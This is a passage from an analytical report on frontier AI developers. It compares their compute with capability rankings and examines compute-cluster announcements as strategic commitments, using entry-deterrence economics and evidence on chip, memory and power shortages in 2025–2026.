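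| Meta | 3 | Llama 4 Maverick (133.0) | 16 | Muse Spark 1.2 (155.2) | 7 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | Grok 4 (146.9) | 8 | Grok 4.6 (156.2) | 7 |

These lags are approximate because a typical score has a margin of error of two or three points either way, equal to two or three months of progress. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.03 points below GPT-5. If it had scored just above GPT-5, Anthropic's lag at the end of 2025 would have been three months instead of five.

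At the end of 2025, developers with more compute generally had better models. Among the five developers compared, this was true of nine of the ten pairs, all except Meta and xAI. By the end of August 2026, the December 2025 compute ranking matched the capability ranking for only seven pairs, because Anthropic had overtaken both OpenAI and DeepMind in capability.

The two developers with the most compute have also released nearly all the record-setting models. Of the 13 models that raised the top ECI score between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI released ten, DeepMind two and Anthropic one. But most leads have been short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

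Other rankings match compute less closely. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, Anthropic led in March 2026 with a rating of 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This is almost the reverse of the compute order, and only one of the six pairs of developers is in the same order in both rankings. But the differences in rating are tiny, and the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53 per cent of the time.

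In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, two Chinese developers and then Google. The developer with more compute ranked higher in six of the ten pairs. Part of Google's lag came from its release schedule. It had not yet released Gemini 4 at the time of the September ranking, and its best model on the ECI in August was from its smaller Flash series.

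Developers' rankings can also change with the type of work. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax preparation, Anthropic's best model passes 10.8 per cent of attempts, Meta's 6 per cent, SpaceXAI's 5, OpenAI's 4.8 and Google's 3.2. In coding, Artificial Analysis had OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first in September, with Meta eight points behind.

### Why can Anthropic compete with OpenAI?

OpenAI had about one and a half times Anthropic's compute in December 2025. That should give OpenAI a lead of less than two months, so Anthropic needed only slightly better methods or a well-timed release to match OpenAI.

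The difference in research capacity was probably smaller than the difference in total compute. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion, or 60 per cent of its cloud bill, on R&D compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI used about half its compute for R&D and the rest to serve around a billion users. If each company divided its chips as it divided its spending, Anthropic had about 720,000 H100-equivalents for R&D and OpenAI had about 870,000, an advantage worth less than a month.

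Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 may have helped too, but probably not much by June, when it released Claude Fable 5. The company reportedly planned to spend $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, about half of OpenAI's quarterly average for the year.

More data is an unlikely explanation. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, argues that Anthropic has by far the least access to data of the leading developers, and that its success is evidence that data matters less than people think. But this argument covers only the amount of data a company can get, and Anthropic may have better data, including data it produces itself.

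That leaves better research as a plausible explanation, though nobody has measured it directly. Mertens and colleagues couldn't rank the leading developers' efficiency with their regression. Anthropic went from five months behind to first place in about half a year, and its research is unlikely to have improved that much relative to OpenAI's that quickly. Release dates and measurement error probably account for some of the change.

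### Why did Meta fall so far behind?

Meta's lag of 16 months at the end of 2025 was far larger than you would expect from its compute. About half of it came from a gap between releases. Llama 4 Maverick was already seven months behind when it came out in April 2025, and Meta didn't release a model with a higher ECI score for another year.

Epoch AI may have overestimated how much of Meta's compute goes to frontier AI, but even the low end of its estimate, 0.61 million H100-equivalents, would give an expected lag of only about five months. Meta also had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for Llama 4 by late 2024, but it used only 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, and never released that model.

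A shortage of data is no more convincing an explanation, since Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Poor research decisions or weak organisation fit the evidence better. Meta seems to have reached the same conclusion. In 2025 it reorganised its AI work, hired researchers from rivals and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI.

Meta's next model, Muse Spark, was about five months behind at its release in April 2026. But the compute available to the company's AI division had roughly quadrupled during 2025, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new staff.

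### Is Grok inefficient?

xAI's training runs have been very large for the results they produced. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3. Anthropic used less than a tenth as much for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a week later and scored about three points higher. Grok 4 took nearly eight times the estimated compute of GPT-5, which beat it by a similar margin a month later.

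The Grok 3 comparison is partly unfair because Claude's score is for a version that reasons before answering, while Grok 3's is not. GPT-4.5, another very large model that doesn't reason first, scored slightly lower than Grok 3. Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

However, only a very large error could explain an eightfold difference. xAI may have done too little research to find good methods before scaling them up. At 35 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, Grok 4's training would occupy all 200,000 chips of the original Colossus for about 80 days, leaving none for experiments. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 used the equivalent of about 36 days of its R&D compute.

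Grok's results look much more normal when judged by the company's total compute. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five developers, which should put it about five months behind. Grok 4 was three months behind at its release, and Grok 4.6 was six months behind.

### Chinese and open-weight models

The differences in compute between American and Chinese developers are larger. Epoch AI analyzed data up to the end of 2025 and found that every model to lead the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

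The gap looks slightly smaller in 2026. Chinese developers raised their own record six times between January and July, with models that came out four to eight months after the first American model to reach the same score, or five and a half months on average. This figure may not be directly comparable to Epoch AI's seven-month average, because a lag measured on release day leaves out the wait for the next model.

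Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July, scored 157.3, slightly higher than the best models from Google, SpaceXAI and Meta as of the end of August. The American lead therefore now depends on OpenAI and Anthropic.

Compute probably explains part of this gap. The leading Chinese models from late 2025 and early 2026 for which Epoch AI has estimates typically used 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The formula predicts that this 11- to 16-fold disadvantage should take 11 to 13 months to overcome. A Chinese model passed GPT-5's score after eight months, although it may have used more compute than the earlier ones. The formula fits Grok 4 much less well. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed Grok 4 in under seven months with about an 86th of the compute, while the formula predicts 20 months.

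Chinese developers may catch up faster than you would expect from their compute, by copying published methods and training on American models' outputs. But China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they have less to spend on salaries and data as well as chips.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have also lagged behind closed models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

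The four-month estimate may be too low. The average difference in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tailor them more closely to the tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

In more recent results, the lag ranges from four to seven months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, reached its score seven months after the first closed model did. Kimi K3, from a company that had released the weights of its earlier models, was a little over four months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

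The gap between open-weight and closed models adds little separate evidence about compute, because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. A company with plenty of compute may also choose to keep its best model closed.

### What can five developers prove?

Anthropic's success shows that a developer can reach first place without the most compute, and Llama 4 shows that a huge stock of chips doesn't guarantee a good model. These two cases don't show how much compute matters on average.

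The rankings can't settle that either. If compute had no effect and the developers finished in random order, nine or more of the ten pairs would still match about 4 per cent of the time, and seven or more would match 24 per cent of the time. The best match is also less impressive because the Arena and Artificial Analysis rankings matched less closely.

The effect of compute is also hard to see because all five developers have enormous amounts of it. Developers with far less compute are missing from the comparison, and apart from a few Chinese companies, they don't come close to the frontier.

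Good models can also help a developer get more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then signed agreements for large expansions with Amazon and Google in April and leased Colossus 1 in May. A comparison of compute and capability at the end of 2026 will partly reflect developers using revenue from successful models to pay for chips.

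Using earlier compute figures should reduce this problem, but it doesn't strengthen the case. Ranking developers by their compute at the end of 2024 put seven of the ten pairs in the right order for models a year later, compared with nine when ranking by compute at the end of 2025. The difference of two pairs could easily be chance.

Comparing models from the same developer is more informative, because the staff and methods are much the same. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model trained with about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and two days later GPT-5, trained with an estimated 13 times as much. GPT-5 scored about 9 points higher, equivalent to eight months of progress, while the formula predicts about a year. The two models differed in more than compute, and the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the result is much closer to the prediction than most of the lags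 between companies.

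## Why announce a cluster years before it exists?

A gigawatt site takes two years or more to build, and other companies have to lend money, make chips and supply power before it can open. The developer therefore has to tell them early how much it wants. It could do that privately, but developers also publish their targets, often long before they have signed contracts for the full amount, because they want to influence people outside the deal.

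### Who the announcements are for

Investors are probably the most important audience. Developers' profits could not pay for their current rate of expansion, so they sell shares or borrow based on a plan. If enough investors believe in the plan, their money makes it more likely to be carried out.

Developers also have to persuade suppliers and the suppliers' lenders. Chip makers have to reserve factory output well in advance, and many data-centre companies borrow to build. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents that some of its suppliers depend on outside finance, and that capacity could arrive late or not at all if that finance becomes unavailable. A big order from a well-known developer can help a supplier make its case for a loan.

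Utilities and governments decide on grid connections, power plants and permits, and they respond to the promise of jobs and tax revenue. A local business association announced the million-chip plan for Colossus.

Researchers want chips for their experiments, so announcing a future cluster can help a developer recruit and keep staff. Musk told SpaceX employees about his 10-gigawatt target. An announcement can also reassure customers that a model will still be available when they need more of it. Rivals might cancel or shrink their own expansions if they believed another developer was about to meet the demand.

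All these people hear the same number. A figure large enough to impress investors may also lead a rival to order more chips.

### "Compute is the ballgame"

In April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, OpenAI sent its investors a memo comparing the two companies' computing capacity, which Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.4. It had identified more than 8 gigawatts for itself and planned to have 30 by 2030. It expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 at the end of 2027, and described its own growth as "materially ahead and widening".

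OpenAI also argued that the lead would reinforce itself, because better infrastructure would produce better models at lower cost, which would bring in customers and revenue to pay for more infrastructure. According to Quartz, OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's caution now looked like a failure to see how fast demand would arrive.

The lead is modest by these figures. OpenAI's advantage in 2025 put it less than two months ahead. If a rival's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, even having twice Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2027 would give a lead of only about three months.

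OpenAI could also reach its 30-gigawatt target while growing more slowly than it did before the memo. Its capacity roughly tripled annually in the two years before the memo, and would now have to grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2 a year, depending on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. Raising the money would be harder. At Epoch AI's rate of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, another 28 gigawatts would cost $840 billion. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI planned to spend around $600 billion on chips and data centres by the end of the decade. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI rents most of its hardware and would still be paying for the newest sites after 2030, but other companies would have to put up much of the capital first.

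### Amodei's case against buying too much

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spent the previous months arguing for restraint. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that he told a conference in December 2025 that some companies were taking on too much risk. Data centres take one to two years to build, so a developer has to choose its 2027 capacity before it knows its 2027 revenue. Amodei could not say whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. The company would lose customers if it bought too little compute and could go bankrupt if it bought too much.

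He worked through an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Suppose Anthropic relied on this trend and ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. If revenue then came to $800 billion, the company could not survive. The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

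Amodei therefore bought enough compute for strong growth, but not for a full tenfold increase every year. He denied that this was timid, saying that Anthropic was buying about as much as the biggest developers. He complained that some competitors seemed not to have done the arithmetic.

### Who was right?

OpenAI was right about demand. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualized rate of 80-fold. Amodei said this was why the company had "difficulties with compute", Fortune (2026) reported two days after Anthropic announced the Colossus lease.

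Filling the gap at short notice was expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, according to its amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and a $2 billion accounting charge for a donation programme. SpaceX received about $5 billion from Anthropic that quarter, so most of the short-term compute was probably at Colossus. Anthropic would have avoided the loss if it had bought the same capacity in advance for 12 per cent less.

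But OpenAI was wrong about who would benefit. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below its target. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays the explanation that the company's latest model, GPT-6.2, had disappointed customers. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 per cent more than it had forecast at the start of the year, and it cut the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion.

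That is a mild version of Amodei's warning that revenue could stall while compute bills keep growing. The two flat months show that extra capacity brings in no revenue by itself if customers prefer another company's model. They don't prove that OpenAI bought too much, and its previous model had sold well.

The memo's forecast for Anthropic also looks too low. OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, but outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each. OpenAI had in effect assumed that Anthropic would stay cautious, but Anthropic kept buying computing capacity.

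By November, Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on compute, with payments running until 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. From then until the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year, so Anthropic's revenue has to grow by more than 70 per cent just to cover them. These commitments are far less reckless than the trillion-dollar order in Amodei's example, but they make the company dependent on continued growth.

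### Can capacity keep a rival out?

OpenAI wrote the memo for investors, but economists have long studied whether a company can also use capacity to discourage competitors. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), Spence described an established firm that builds more capacity than it normally needs. Newcomers stay out of the market because they expect that, if they entered, the firm would use its spare capacity to increase output and push the price below their costs.

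Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, asked whether an established firm would really flood the market once a newcomer had arrived. Flooding the market hurts both firms, so a newcomer has no reason to fear it unless it would then be the established firm's most profitable choice. Building early can make it the most profitable choice, because once a firm has paid for a factory and can't get the money back, each extra unit costs it little and it will want to produce more. In Dixit's model, capacity that the firm would leave idle does not deter newcomers.

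Economists call such an investment a commitment, an action that is hard to reverse and so makes a stated plan believable. Its opposite is cheap talk, a statement the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning. *Only the illusion of possible collusion* tested cheap talk in a laboratory game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. Players correctly revised their expectations of a competitor's next move only when they believed that they and the competitor shared a goal. AI developers aren't in quite the same situation, but they have at least as much reason to doubt each other's statements.

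*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) shows how an early announcement can work without scaring anyone. It considers products that become more useful as more people adopt them, such as computer systems that share software. If a company announces a new system before it is ready, some buyers wait for it. The old system then has fewer users when the new one arrives, so the new one may win when it would otherwise have lost, even if users as a whole would have been better off with the old system.

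Their argument applies poorly to AI customers, who can switch companies from one year to the next. Quartz reported that by April 2026 OpenAI's share of American companies' AI spending had fallen from 50 to 27 per cent, while Anthropic's had risen to 40 per cent. A promise of 30 gigawatts in 2030 gives a customer little reason to accept a worse model today. It might persuade investors to stay out of a competitor's share sale, but in November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

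### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to build a cluster. If only one builds, it earns 100. If both build, they compete for customers and earn 40 each. A firm that doesn't build earns nothing. The result depends on what a cluster costs.

| Cost of a cluster | Profit if only one firm builds | Profit for each if both build | Rival's best response to a committed builder |
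|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | −10 | Stay out |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | Build |

At a cost of 50, only one cluster can be profitable. If the first firm has truly committed to building, the second would lose 10 by building too, so it stays out. At a cost of 30, the second firm makes a profit of at least 10 whatever the first does, so both firms build and the announcement does not deter the second.

Even at a cost of 50, an announcement alone may not work. The second firm knows that the first would also lose 10 if both built, and might back down. If it thinks the first firm will build with probability *p*, its expected profit from building is:

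40*p* + 100(1 − *p*) − 50 = 50 − 60*p*

This is negative only when *p* is above five-sixths, meaning that the second firm is more than 83 per cent sure the announced cluster will exist. Developers have often missed their dates, so few announcements deserve that much confidence when they are made.

The first firm can make its plan more believable by spending some of the money. Say it has already paid 11 of the 50 and can't get it back. Finishing costs another 39 and brings in at least 40, so it will finish even if the other firm builds too. Spending a little over a fifth of the cost therefore commits it to the whole cluster. If both firms do this before either notices the other's spending, both finish and each loses 10.

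### Which case does frontier AI resemble?

The cheaper case better describes the five largest developers, because their market has been growing fast enough for several of them to expand at once. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, and OpenAI's grew by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026.

These companies also have existing businesses to protect. In the example, a firm that stays out earns nothing, but a developer that stops building will probably see its models fall behind and its customers leave. If it would lose 20 by staying out, it would rather build a cluster for 50 and lose 10.

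A developer with too many chips can rent them out, which makes building even less risky but also makes spending on chips a weaker commitment in Dixit's sense. SpaceX spent billions on Colossus and then leased a large part of it to a competitor, so that spending didn't commit it to using the chips for Grok.

Large clusters may discourage a sixth or seventh developer while having little effect on the first five. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei predicted that three or perhaps four companies would share the market, as in cloud computing, because entry takes so much capital and skill. A newcomer with $100 billion would still have to match everything else the established companies do, and its success would reduce everyone's profits.

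This could change if money becomes scarce. OpenAI's losses show that building alongside a rival isn't yet profitable for everyone, and investors are covering those losses in the hope of larger profits later. If they stop, a committed rival with plenty of cash could make a weaker developer scale back.

### What paper mills did

Paper companies also announce expensive plants years in advance, and many never build them. In *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, Christensen and Caves (1997) studied capacity expansions in eleven branches of the North American industry. They asked why firms abandoned projects they had announced, and in particular how firms reacted when rivals then announced projects they could not have expected.

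Christensen and Caves used a logit model, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome. They report coefficients from several versions in a supplement to the paper. Each additional unexpected project by a rival in the following year raised the odds of abandonment by about 25 per cent. When they counted only projects in the same region, the increase was 63 per cent. On average, then, rivals' announcements discouraged building.

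The average combines two opposite effects. Unexpected announcements by rivals led firms to abandon projects only in the less concentrated branches, where many companies shared the market. In the more concentrated branches, such announcements made firms more likely to finish their projects. This may be because a firm with few competitors loses a visible share of the market if it lets one of them expand alone.

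Frontier AI is highly concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 per cent of the $1.57 trillion in signed compute contracts counted in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). If developers behave like paper manufacturers, a surprise announcement by one of them should make the others more determined to complete their own clusters. The comparison is limited because the paper industry is much older and grows more slowly. But paper manufacturers abandoned fewer projects where demand was growing faster, which suggests that AI's faster growth would also make developers less likely to abandon theirs.

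The clearest warning sign in the study that a project would be abandoned was a missing date. The odds of abandonment were about 30 times as high for a project announced without a date as for a similar project with one. If a dated project had a 5 per cent chance of being dropped, a similar undated one would have a chance of about 62 per cent. The plan for a million chips in Memphis also had no date, yet it was nearly complete within two years, which is unusual.

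Firms with small market shares announced a disproportionate number of projects and abandoned more of them. Each additional percentage point of market share lowered the odds of abandonment by about 14 per cent. Small firms abandoned more projects partly because they more often planned mills on undeveloped land, which is riskier than adding a machine at an existing site, but they also abandoned more projects at existing sites.

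Christensen and Caves tried six measures of a firm's reputation for finishing announced projects, and none clearly predicted whether the firm would finish its next one. The measures were crude because they had no records from before 1977. Still, the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 122 days xAI took to build its first cluster when judging SpaceX's current targets.

### How binding are the announcements?

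"Announcing a cluster" can mean anything from giving a figure in a speech to starting construction. The table ranks five kinds of announcement from least to most binding.

| Type | Example | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Target | OpenAI's 30 gigawatts by 2030 | Some embarrassment |
| Letter of intent | Nvidia and OpenAI, at least 10 gigawatts (September 2025) | Very little before a final contract |
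| Cancellable contract | Anthropic and SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion | Payments until the notice period ends |
| Non-cancellable contract | Anthropic and Amazon, at least $110 billion | The full minimum, with narrow exceptions |
| Ground broken | Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin | Whatever the builder has spent and can't recover |

A letter of intent can sound much firmer than it is. Nvidia and OpenAI's letter included a planned investment by Nvidia of up to $100 billion. Two months later, Nvidia told its shareholders that it couldn't be sure the companies would sign a final agreement.

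A cancellable contract may guarantee only a small part of its headline value, as the SpaceX lease shows. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the fixed periods end in early 2027. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would owe $9.3 billion for the notice period, about 8 per cent of the $120.5 billion maximum.

Anthropic's agreements with the big cloud companies are much harder to escape. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum spending of $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts if the supplier doesn't fix a serious breach, and it can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

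Some of Anthropic's commitments are less firm. Of the $895.4 billion total in its filing of 2 November, $213.8 billion (24 per cent) came from agreements that one side could still terminate or that depended on conditions such as financing, sites and permits, according to Radar Digital. Commitments are firmer closer to the payment date, and these agreements account for only 6 per cent of the payments due in the first year.

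A non-cancellable contract binds the buyer to pay, but it doesn't guarantee that the data centre will open on time, and it doesn't bind the buyer's own customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's cloud commitments of at least $475 billion with the about $10.8 billion of future business that its customers had contracted for as of June. Many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. This mismatch makes Anthropic's contracts a strong commitment, because the company will have to keep selling whatever happens to demand.

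Breaking ground comes last in the table because it is physical and easy to check. It can still be a weaker commitment than a large contract, because clearing land is cheap. In Epoch AI's cost model, buildings, land and utility works make up about a third of the total, and the rest is servers, which arrive near the end. A builder with finished but empty halls has still spent more than the fifth that was enough in the two-firm example. But its customer may have spent nothing and can still withdraw, as OpenAI did from the Abilene expansion.

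Outsiders know much less about OpenAI's contracts. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed deals, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. No public document gives the cancellation terms for $688 billion of that, or 94 per cent. The rest, with CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras, is partly cancellable. OpenAI hasn't published a share-offering document, so these figures come from its suppliers' filings and from company announcements. Its contracts may be as strict as Anthropic's, but a commitment can deter only rivals who know about it, and public documents don't show how much of its planned capacity OpenAI would still have to pay for if its revenue stayed flat.

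## Can one developer's expansion deprive others of chips, memory and power?

A developer's supply contract can slow a rival down even if it doesn't deter it. A new memory factory takes at least two years to build, so in the meantime buyers have to share roughly what existing factories can make. If one developer reserves a fifth of that, the others wait longer or pay more, even if the developer's own data centre opens a year late and the memory sits in a warehouse.

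In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit by making its competitors' inputs more expensive, even if its own costs rise too. It doesn't have to sell at a loss or drive anyone out of the market. Rivals with higher costs produce less, which raises the price customers pay. The firm gains if that price rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose a developer has fixed the price of most of its memory supply in advance, and its bulk order then makes memory more expensive. Serving a customer now costs a rival $3 more, but costs the developer only $1 more. If the price customers pay rises by $2, the developer earns $1 more per customer.

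Frontier developers would gain time as well as money by depriving rivals of supplies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic, which amounted to a lead of less than two months. If Anthropic had been unable to get any more chips, it would have needed nearly four and a half months to catch up through better methods alone, and longer if OpenAI had kept growing. Nobody has come close to cutting off a rival completely, so the real effects should be smaller.

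### Chips and packaging

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for most AI chips. Each processor needs packaging, which means mounting it next to its memory on a shared base. Companies book packaging capacity years ahead. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (NewMaxx, 2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Google has reserved capacity on Intel's packaging lines for 2028. Broadcom would take about a year to ship three million TPUs at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

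OpenAI is designing its own chips, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* suggests that it may use Samsung's factories as well as TSMC's. But Samsung has little spare capacity left, according to Hsiao's *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry that is running out* (2026).

Chip designers such as Nvidia and Google generally make these bookings and then decide which developers get the finished chips. Nvidia has a reason to spread them among several developers, since it would otherwise depend on a single customer. Google competes with some of the companies it supplies. In March 2026 it told Meta that it couldn't provide all the capacity Meta wanted for running Gemini, Google's AI model, and the shortfall delayed some of Meta's AI projects, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Nusca (2026), in *Google*.

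In that case, one developer's shortage clearly held up another's work, but the delay doesn't look deliberate. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April that the company's cloud revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand.

Rental prices give a rough idea of how much the shortage affects rivals. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 per cent in 2026, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. At that price, a rival with a fixed budget gets 23 per cent fewer hours. If its effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, the loss sets it back by a little over a month.

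### Grid connections and turbines

A grid connection belongs to a particular site, so whoever leases the site also takes the connection. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its data-centre partner Fluidstack dealt with this by working with several developers that already had power, permits and construction crews at different sites, rather than waiting for one company to acquire everything.

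Anthropic had contracted for 15 gigawatts of compute by October 2026, but only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts was tied to specific sites, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). About 2.5 gigawatts will come from gas plants at the sites. Four-fifths of that capacity will use simple turbines and engines, which burn more fuel per unit of electricity than modern combined-cycle plants. Developers may be accepting less efficient equipment because they can get it sooner.

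Because large power plants take years to build, developers are now reserving the machinery themselves. Anthropic paid $3.4 billion for commitments covering 1.7 gigawatts of heavy-duty gas generators. That is $2 billion per gigawatt, about a twentieth of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt cluster. A developer could therefore afford to reserve more generators than it needs, and a rival that couldn't get any might have to leave chips switched off that cost much more than the generators. Large transformers create a similar risk, because manufacturers build them to order and a site can't run without them.

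But Anthropic's reservation is small compared with total demand. The Better Data Center Project counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, about a hundred times Anthropic's reservation. Another 200 gigawatts of new fossil-fuel plants is under construction for the grid. Power equipment is scarce mainly because so many companies want it at once.

### The memory shortage

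The evidence of a shortage is strongest for memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix took about 64 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and account for 83 per cent of HBM revenue, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*.

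Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027. SK Hynix describes its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation. Its signed long-term agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, reported that these agreements are with 14 customers, including large cloud companies. The contracts normally last five years, though some customers have asked for longer terms. Customers pay deposits or give other assurances that they will buy.

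Customers want more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix can supply, and some are considering stacks of eight layers instead of 12. With the same number of stacks per chip, the same amount of DRAM would then equip 50% more chips, each with less memory.

High memory prices have increased supply very little so far. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80 per cent that quarter, yet it plans to open its new factories in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, because it worries about having too much capacity.

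In June the investment bank Jefferies expected the memory shortage to ease in 2028. SK Hynix thinks it could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

The research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 121 per cent in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to a more expensive generation. If HBM makes up a tenth of the $26 billion cost of a gigawatt cluster's servers and networking, the increase would add about $3 billion, or 8 per cent of the cluster's full cost. A well-funded developer could pay that, but being refused the memory altogether would be much worse.

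### What did OpenAI reserve in Korea?

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate. The two companies planned to increase production, targeting 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes hundreds of chips. The announcement didn't include a price, a completion date or a minimum purchase.

Reuters (2025) described the agreements as initial deals for up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said this was about double the world's HBM production at the time. The common claim that OpenAI would take 40 per cent of the world's DRAM comes from dividing 900,000 by a world capacity of about 2.07 million wafers a month, a figure given by Tom's Hardware. That calculation compares a 2029 target with 2025 capacity. If capacity grew by 10 per cent a year, OpenAI's share in 2029 would be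 about 30 per cent.

The 900,000 wafers were a production target, not a binding order, according to *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026). A purchase of that size would be enormous, but OpenAI had reserved far less than the headlines implied.

Memory was already running short before the deal. Micron, the third large memory maker, had raised its prices by 30 per cent in September, according to Burch's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (2026). The table shows the sequence.

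| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Suppliers hold 13 to 17 weeks of DRAM |
| July 2025 | Stocks are down to 3 to 8 weeks |
| September 2025 | Micron raises prices by 30 per cent |
| 1 October 2025 | OpenAI announces its agreements |
| October 2025 | Stocks are down to 2 to 4 weeks, and SK Hynix has sold all its output for 2026 |
| November 2025 | Samsung raises server memory prices by up to 60 per cent |
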